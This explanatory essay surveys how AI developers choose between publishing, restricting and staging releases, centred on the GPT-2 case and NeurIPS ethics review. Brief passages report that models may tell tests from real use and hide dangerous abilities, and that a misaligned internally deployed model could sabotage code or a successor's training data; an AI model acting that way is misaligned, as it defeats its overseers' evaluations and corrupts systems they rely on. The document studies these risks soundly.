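# How AI developers decide whether to publish, restrict, release or pause frontier research

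## What is being decided, and by what criteria

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among their Chinese counterparts. These companies produce both research findings and models, and for each one somebody has to decide who else gets it, in what form and how soon. A company may publish everything, sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, limit access to users it has picked, keep the model for its own staff, or delay building it. Researchers, conferences and governments also influence some of these decisions.

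AI researchers usually share their work. As evidence of this norm, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to conferences that require code and data along with a paper, and to the backlash among AI researchers against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Openness spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists build on one another's work. But the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, says both that AI research should stay open to all and that prudence requires restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya examine the conflict between these two principles.

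### Why anyone would withhold a true result

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI dual-use, meaning that people can use AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, for civilian or military ends, and more broadly for good or bad ones. For example, an audio editor can use voice cloning to fix a misspoken line in a recording, and a scammer can use it to imitate someone's relative on the phone. Brundage and colleagues wanted researchers in the most worrying areas to assess the risks of their work before publishing it, and suggested that a central body might license access to some results. A year later, OpenAI brought the question of whether to publish to wide attention with its language model GPT-2.

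A broader term from philosophy is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that the actual or potential spread of true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. One of his examples is his father, who, when work made him miss a televised football match, would plan to watch the repeat and avoid the news until then. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the game live, would always hint at the result. He meant no harm, but the true information spoiled the match. Bostrom set out to catalogue such harms and expressly left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a result an information hazard therefore does not by itself give a reason to withhold it.

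### What a developer can let out

Ideas spread most easily because they hardly need to be transmitted. Bostrom gives the example of the fission bomb. A suitably prepared developer who has the general idea can work out the details, and just knowing that someone has built one makes others more likely to succeed. Drawing attention to an idea already in print can also make it more dangerous, because an adversary with countless possible ways of doing harm then learns which one the experts fear. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because people tend to assume that a hidden idea is worth having.

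A paper discloses the method as well as the idea, but a reader who wants the result still has to rebuild it. Code and training data make that easier. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and the components that help them replicate it. Training data belongs to both of the last two, because outsiders need it to look for biases and can also train another model on it. The Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection, contributed to many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

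Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that set the strengths of the connections in a neural network. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but once its weights are released, anyone can copy them by downloading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis produced with the help of over 100 experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy keeps it. The developer cannot make those people install a fix. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own material, to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

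Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release (whether a component is available at all) from access (whether people have the hardware, skill and money to use it). They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on one's own machines required at least eight high-end processors, costing about $200,000 upfront, not including servers. A criminal gang could raise that sum, renting is cheaper, and some small models that imitate a larger one run on a personal computer. Cost slows the spread of open weights but does not permanently limit it.

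A developer that offers access through a server, without releasing the weights, keeps far more control. It can log what people ask, limit how much they use and cut them off. Closed models can still reach a very large public, because a well-designed chat window lets people without technical training use a powerful system, including people with bad intentions. Switching off the server does not take back the outputs users already have. Engineers can use such outputs to train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

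How close a capability is to sustained malicious use matters more than whether it exists. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a path from awareness (a malicious person learns that the thing is possible) through deployment (they can make it work) to sustained use (they gain enough from it to continue). Three years before the paper, researchers had demonstrated Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's facial expressions in live video, but they had not shared their code, and no easily usable product had followed. Synthetic photographs of faces, by contrast, became widely accessible. For more than a year only people with some technical skill could make good ones, but then websites offered them to anybody at a click. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an "access ratchet" because it generally cannot be undone.

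### The options for release

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide a release decision into content, timing and distribution. The content can range from a running system to a paper that omits some details. On timing, Ovadya and Whittlestone list immediate release, release on a set date, a review every couple of months, waiting for an outside event (such as another group replicating the work), and staged release of successively stronger versions. The developer can distribute the work to the public, to applicants it approves individually, to people who have passed an audit, or to an informal circle of trusted research groups.

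Developers can combine these choices freely. A laboratory might publish its paper now, give vetted researchers the weights months later and never release the training data. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that full openness was not the default even in 2019, since most researchers did not always publish a system that others could simply run, often for practical or commercial reasons.

Solaiman places the options on a single scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the third and fourth levels in the table, the model stays on the provider's servers. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model.

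| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything, including keeping the model's existence secret | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | A weaker version or narrower access first, more later | Stop before the next stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the provider's servers | Watch, filter, switch off | Midjourney |
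| Cloud or API | Requests by program, sometimes fine-tuning | Track users, limit or revoke access | GPT-3 at launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Very little | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

With each step down the table, outside researchers can examine more and the developer can prevent less. Solaiman acknowledges that the scale is a simplification. Staged release fits the scale poorly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five levels describe how much access people have. The lower end also needs finer divisions. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a language model from a research community of more than 1,000 people, as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues place it one step short of that because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

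A developer that shares downloadable weights with only a small group depends on everyone in it not to pass them on. Solaiman considers this kind of gating technically unreliable, though she thinks it still creates a barrier. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

The value of a restriction depends a good deal on lead time, the period before someone else makes the same thing available. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By August, the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months, according to a UK government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That is roughly how much lead time a company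 can expect to gain by keeping the weights of a strong hacking model to itself, though it might gain more if the model is well ahead of its closed rivals. A few months can matter. In computer security, people who discover a flaw commonly delay publishing it to give the maker time to fix it.

A related test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This test keeps developers from treating every release as a catastrophe. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if each developer measures its new model against the last one released, every step can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate before release, which is the only time an estimate can make a difference for open weights.

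Holding back also has drawbacks. Whittlestone and Ovadya fear that it would leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations, and Solaiman has much the same concern about large technology companies. Open weights let people adapt a model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. A company that restricts a model for safety usually also protects its business, and it can be very hard for outsiders to tell which motive drove the decision.

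### Decisions that come before release

By the time a developer considers releasing a model, it has already made several decisions about it. Bengio and colleagues describe development as overlapping stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses, typically alternating between training and tests. After each round of tests, the developer can stop, change the method or carry on without anyone outside knowing there was a choice.

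Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest moving some of the scrutiny even earlier, to the choice of what to research. Medical and behavioural scientists already submit proposals to review boards before they begin. But they admit that much AI research aims at very general abilities, so a reviewer cannot simply approve the beneficial projects and stop the others.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because their own researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable they have. A model described as "not released" could therefore already be in heavy use. On their argument, a company that automates some of this labour improves its next model sooner, which widens its lead,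 and it may then see less reason to show competitors what it has.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. That seems the better definition for judging risk, because a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data even if the company also sold the model to customers.

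Outsiders see little of this. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later, Charnock and colleagues cited a California law, SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. They also cited a European code of practice that calls for a description of how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public.

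### Four criteria from responsible innovation

Deciding early has a well-known drawback, which David Collingridge stated in 1982: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. This happens gradually with most technologies, but it can happen within hours for an open-weight model.

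Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, offered a way of deciding under such conditions. They developed it partly through work with a geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) project funded by the UK research councils. Boyarskaya and colleagues have since applied the framework's four dimensions to AI research.

Anticipation means working out in advance what research could lead to. Someone deciding on a release would ask what a hostile or careless person could do with it, who would get hurt, and how soon others will have the same thing. They would also have to consider combinations, since two papers that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem.

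Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions, interests and limits. A company doing this would ask what it stands to gain from a choice, and whether it would read the evidence the same way if it stood to gain from the opposite choice. Boyarskaya and colleagues are particularly concerned with the belief that a technique is neutral, or that adopting it is bound to be beneficial. A company's unexamined belief in its own caution would be just as much of a problem.

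Inclusion means involving people outside the deciding group in the decision, including those it affects. A decision-maker asks who will bear the consequences and whether any of them had a say. Boyarskaya and colleagues hold that these people have to be in the conversation, and that imagining what they might think does not count. If Solaiman is right that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies, hiring more thoughtful staff would not be enough.

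Responsiveness is the ability and willingness to change plans because of what the other three reveal. A developer is responsive if someone can name a finding that would change its plan, and if it could still change the plan when that finding arrived.

### Five questions for every case

Nobody can apply these criteria to a decision without knowing some plain facts about it. Five questions bring them out.

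1. What did the developer, or whoever acted in its place, decide? A full answer covers content, timing and distribution, and it counts a decision to use a model internally or to stop training it.
2. Who decided? It may have been a research team, a chief executive, a conference committee or a government department, and the person who announced the decision need not be the one who made it.
3. On what evidence? Test results are the usual kind, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that a dangerous ability can escape notice.
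4. Whom did they consult? It matters whether outsiders spoke before the decision or heard about it afterwards, and whether anyone was free to disagree.
5. What could they undo? A company can close a server or restart a paused training run. It cannot call back weights that strangers have downloaded, and it cannot make people forget an idea.

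## GPT-2: a model released in stages

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but did not publish it in full until November.

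Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

### The discussion inside OpenAI

A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that almost every release decision there began with many staff playing with a new system. When they played with GPT-2 in 2018, they asked one another whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Most people were confused, including Cameron. Some said not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. People were thinking about misinformation on Facebook, and GPT-2 readily wrote stories about things that had never happened. The model also kept improving as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and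 about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and alarmed colleagues much more by sending them the samples with a note of how many tries each had taken.

Concern about misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron and a colleague on the policy team described the decision as partly symbolic. They expected AI to advance quickly and thought laboratories would be unable to change their publishing habits in five years' time if nobody started while the stakes were low. OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related design. Cameron's group concluded that others were about to publicise the same ability, and that OpenAI should do so first and frame the discussion.

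The evidence at this stage was limited to staff impressions of sample texts, a judgment about the political climate and a guess about a competitor. Cameron's account includes no measurement of whether the text could deceive anybody. As late as April 2019, a colleague pointed out to Cameron that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

### The February announcement

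OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. It did much worse on technical ones, and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that malicious users could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and produce spam and fake or abusive social media posts.

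OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of four versions of the model, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger sets of weights. In the licence, OpenAI asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output, but Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce these requests. OpenAI's announcement credits eleven people with commenting on drafts, several from outside the company, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the legal scholar Ryan Calo.

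In February, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and planned to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not promise to release the full model later. OpenAI began using the term "staged release" only in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", which makes the plan sound more settled in February than it was.

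| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two largest models, to selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a model-sharing contract for others to reuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them.)

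### What OpenAI learned between stages

In a staged release, the developer watches what people do with the current version and uses what it learns to decide when to release the next one. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape Collingridge's dilemma by learning about a technology's effects faster while slowing its irreversible spread.

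Staged release depends on weaker models giving some warning about stronger ones. If a type of misuse becomes worthwhile only with the full-size model, nobody will see it in the earlier stages. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by giving the larger models to four university groups under contract. In its May decision, it also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

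In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. In the post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

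Cornell researchers also had people rate the text's credibility out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the full model's gain of only 0.19 over the 774-million model as a reason to publish. This is a marginal-risk argument that uses a model OpenAI itself had released in August as the baseline. The gain over the 355-million model, released in May, is 0.84. The scores also leave out much of what a propagandist would care about, such as how many bad drafts they must discard for each good one.

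To test deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology, which showed that such misuse was possible but not that any extremist group would attempt it.

The University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could recognise GPT-2's text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. Only about one flagged article in six would be machine-written. OpenAI concluded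 that detection needed human judgment and information about where a text came from. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and acknowledged that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it.

The fourth partner, the University of Oregon, developed tests for bias. OpenAI also ran in-house tests for gender, racial and religious bias, but called them incomplete.

### Why others had to hold back too

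This work would matter little if someone else published an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI said in February that other groups could reproduce GPT-2, and claimed only that its strategy would limit how many did so at first.

Shevlane gives several reasons why AI research is badly suited to a coordinated delay. The research is spread across many organisations, and the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 of them. More than half of the papers usually come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of what someone needs to replicate a model is already in print. Researchers also have a reason to replicate a fashionable model, because it is a good subject for a paper.

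The remaining obstacle to replicating the model was money. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training the full model would cost around $50,000 in rented computing, and perhaps double that with trial and error. He expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used around $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided for free. He distrusted authority and had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more appealing to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

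Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark gave him more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea. Leahy then took the risk more seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He next spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that the precedent mattered more because laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and would need to feel free to take their time. Leahy immediately changed his mind and did not release his model.

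His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so the practical stakes were lower than they had seemed. The episode still shows how informal the arrangement was, because it depended on a student choosing to write to OpenAI and on an argument from someone who did not work there.

On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a model of the full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica in *OpenGPT-2* that anyone could download. They pointed out that delaying release relies on replication being difficult, and thought they had shown that it was not. Their project used $500,000 of free computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it on ten different attempts, and that a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. The students had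 emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but received no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team.

Google again provided the free computing, through a programme run by its cloud business. According to Gokaslan, the team running it wanted papers that showed off Google's own chips, which for a while made large models much easier to train. After the attention Leahy had attracted, the team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer more precisely, for instance towards the style of a conspiracy forum. Salesforce had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, but not OpenAI's policy team.

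Other groups did limit what they released. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, then a small company building a chatbot, trained its own version and said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies found it easier than universities did to hold work back because managers can review a paper before it is published.

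He calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that after four to seven months, a malicious person could download something similar to the full model. After that, OpenAI's restriction protected little. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to release.

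### The objections of 2019

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before it told other scientists, and during 2019 it was raising money and moving away from being a non-profit. One researcher mocked the claim of danger by pointing out that GPT-2 had improved the record perplexity on a standard test only from 18.3 to 17.5. Perplexity is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word. The example was selective, since perplexity on another test in OpenAI's announcement fell from 99 to 8.6. But neither figure measures how persuasive a fake article would be.

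Howard thought his colleagues were missing the point by looking for a new algorithm. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by what GPT-2 could do, and he argued that showing that something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology. This is a good answer to the charge that the model was nothing special, but it also means that the announcement itself revealed a lot. OpenAI defended going to the press by saying that AI researchers could not solve misuse alone, so governments and the public needed warning. Shevlane doubts that any laboratory could have avoided suspicion about its motives, because a powerful new ability brings its makers scientific credit as well as creating a risk, and a warning about the risk also sounds like a claim to the credit. This does not settle whether OpenAI wanted to warn people or to gain credit, since its public statements would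 have looked much the same either way.

Researchers also objected that withholding the model kept them from studying it. Rowan Zellers, then at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that not releasing it was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no way to respond once adversaries built their own. His team trained a model called Grover to write fake news and found that an adapted version was good at detecting Grover's articles. They published the detector but at first gave the largest generator only to researchers who emailed them. Howard worried that a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000 to train a model, while small organisations that might help to counter it could not.

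In reply, OpenAI pointed to the partnerships and the published sample outputs. A member of its policy team also told Shevlane that AI researchers have no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI was talking to disinformation experts. That point is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping everyone else out. OpenAI had only four partners, and its terms could be restrictive. Zellers recalled that it offered a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights. His group and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own versions after failing to get adequate access, so the restriction helped to produce the replicas that undermined it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering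 results without fear of losing access.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, which was a better way to give researchers access. GPT-3 was also much slower to replicate, because training it took over 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2.

OpenAI had called its February decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for withholding news of a flaw until its maker can fix it. Howard accepted the parallel and did not want AI to adopt a norm of springing threats on unprepared people. But nobody could issue a fix for readers' willingness to believe a plausible article, and the closest substitute, the detector, fell well short of what OpenAI thought necessary. The analogy also does not clearly favour delay, since Salesforce used it to justify publishing CTRL, arguing that defenders need access to the tools they defend against.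 OpenAI made only a modest claim for the comparison, noting that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication and hoping that GPT-2 would give AI a case to discuss.

The Salesforce researchers argued more generally that a model's effects depend mostly on what other people do with it after release, so its makers are the wrong people to regulate. They noted that training GPT-2 cost an estimated $250,000, whereas adapting a similar model to a new task might cost $3. OpenAI's policy staff drew the opposite conclusion from these costs, arguing that if training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, a laboratory that publishes the weights gives up its one chance to influence how people use them.

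### The search for misuse

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

That is weak evidence about what people had done. People running covert campaigns try to hide them, and a detector that misses one fake in twenty and wrongly flags many human-written texts is poorly suited to finding a few hundred planted posts. The search also took place before OpenAI released its largest model, so it could not show what happened afterwards.

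If there really was little misuse, the danger may have been small. GPT-2 needed several tries to produce a good passage, and OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely once such models were more reliable and coherent. Alternatively, the delay may have given people time to prepare. For that to be the main explanation, the preparations must have been good enough to deter a determined propagandist, and by November they amounted to an inadequate detector, some research and more public awareness. The small danger seems the more likely explanation for GPT-2 itself, but we can't be sure because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

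The absence of harm is even weaker evidence of whether the staged release changed researchers' habits. What other laboratories did next is better evidence. In early 2020 Google did not release the weights of a new chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters, which Cameron attributes to concern about text generation. GPT-2 appears to have influenced both decisions, but Shevlane could not get interviews with the people behind either model, and a company may withhold a model to avoid bad press without sharing the concern behind it.

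Clark has since become warier of arguing from risks that have not yet appeared. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he calls it a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still stands by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the effects and spread of AI more systematically.

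## Impact statements and review panels for AI papers

OpenAI alone decided how to release GPT-2, and other groups with similar models mostly set their own rules. Some researchers wanted a shared procedure instead, with a panel to examine risky work before publication. In early March 2019, about three weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner to try out the idea.

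### A mock review panel

The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough that could be used maliciously. Each breakthrough consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The breakthroughs were in generating video, automatically finding security flaws in software, and conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups ran the same exercise. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* describes the considerations that came up, but not what the panels decided.

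Some of these were ordinary questions of risk assessment: how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, whether anyone could separate the good uses from the bad, and what would be lost by a delay. Others concerned time. Another laboratory might publish the same result within months or a few years, so Leibowicz and colleagues thought a panel could more realistically aim to delay a result than to suppress it. Several participants doubted that a company could keep a large project secret even that long. A delay also achieves little unless somebody uses it to prepare, which raised the question of who could build defences and how much notice they would need. Many participants added that it is easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. If serious harm looks likely, a company may do better not to start a project than to fund it and then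 withhold the result.

Twenty AI researchers then answered a short survey. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific and did not say how large each group was. The researchers did agree that any restrictions on research should follow rules common to the whole field. The replicas of GPT-2 that appeared later that year illustrated the need for common rules.

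### The NeurIPS impact statement

A conference can impose a common rule on everyone who submits, and researchers badly want to be accepted because publication brings jobs and grants. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, required submissions to its 2020 meeting to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply.

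*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared this rule with older kinds of oversight. The institutional review boards that approve studies on human subjects consider harm to those subjects, but not what others might later do with the findings. Funding bodies ask about later effects, but mainly beneficial ones. NeurIPS was unusual in asking nearly all its authors about harmful uses of finished work.

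NeurIPS could not reject a paper for a weak impact statement alone. But it might reject a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, according to the call for papers as quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. If technical reviewers flagged an otherwise strong paper, ethics advisers assessed it. Of more than 11,000 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

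Authors had little faith in impact statements. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact for the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers and found that more than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed reviewers had not considered the statements at all. Almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. The survey measured only what researchers believed, and reviewers may have been more diligent. Still, researchers who expect nobody to read a statement have little reason to work on it in the week of a deadline. Prunkl and colleagues report that several referees complained on social media about the statements' quality.

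Weak impact statements may have been due as much to a lack of help as to a lack of effort. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nanoscientists applying for a British grant had to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further brought in specialists from other disciplines.

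In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. It also published ethics guidelines (NeurIPS, 2021), asking authors, for example, whether their data contained personal information or might encode bias. The checklist spread to other venues. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language technology conferences, based its own largely on the NeurIPS version.

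### What the ethics reviewers saw

NeurIPS also enlarged its ethics review in 2021, recruiting 105 reviewers and giving them every flagged paper, including those that would probably be rejected on technical grounds. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the aim was to educate authors rather than police them. The table shows their counts alongside those of Prunkl and colleagues for 2020 and NeurIPS (2023) for the two later years.

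| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 11,000 | 13 (otherwise strong papers only) | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 (main track) | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | None given |

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the 2022 outcomes, and it counts 500 flagged papers that year, not 474. The conference eventually accepted all eight of the conditional papers from 2021. It rejected the ninth paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.

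NeurIPS very rarely rejected a paper on ethical grounds. This is not reassuring, because reviewers did not reliably find the papers that needed attention. Of the papers flagged in 2021, 97% were flagged by only one of their reviewers. In a separate experiment, the conference had sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with only three in common. If both had flagged at random, the expected overlap would have been less than one paper, so they were responding to something real, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended largely on who read it.

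The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. When two of them assessed the same paper, only one found an ethical issue in 26% of cases, and neither did in about 35%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them. Others failed to flag papers on generating faces or voices, which the chairs found only by searching for keywords late in the process. Those omissions are the most worrying for publication decisions, since synthetic faces and voices are an obvious tool for fraud.

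Many of the issues concerned consent, copyright, the pay of data labelers, or the use of datasets that their creators had already withdrawn, rather than misuse of the finished work. The ethics reviewers usually asked for more discussion in the paper, but sometimes they recommended restricting the release of data or code. Some authors improved their papers considerably in response.

False alarms continued in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers. The next year, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, and the share of all papers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. NeurIPS took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, though the new requirement may explain part of the fall, since reviewers could no longer flag a paper without naming a problem. The Association for Computational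 Linguistics (ACL) handled false alarms by having its ethics chairs screen flagged papers first. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs sent 75 of 391 flagged papers for full ethics review, and the committee recommended rejecting four.

### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for this year's main track requires the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harm, and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material. Discussion in the main text now counts towards the nine-page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. Reviewers should not usually hold it against authors if they answer "no" to some checklist items.

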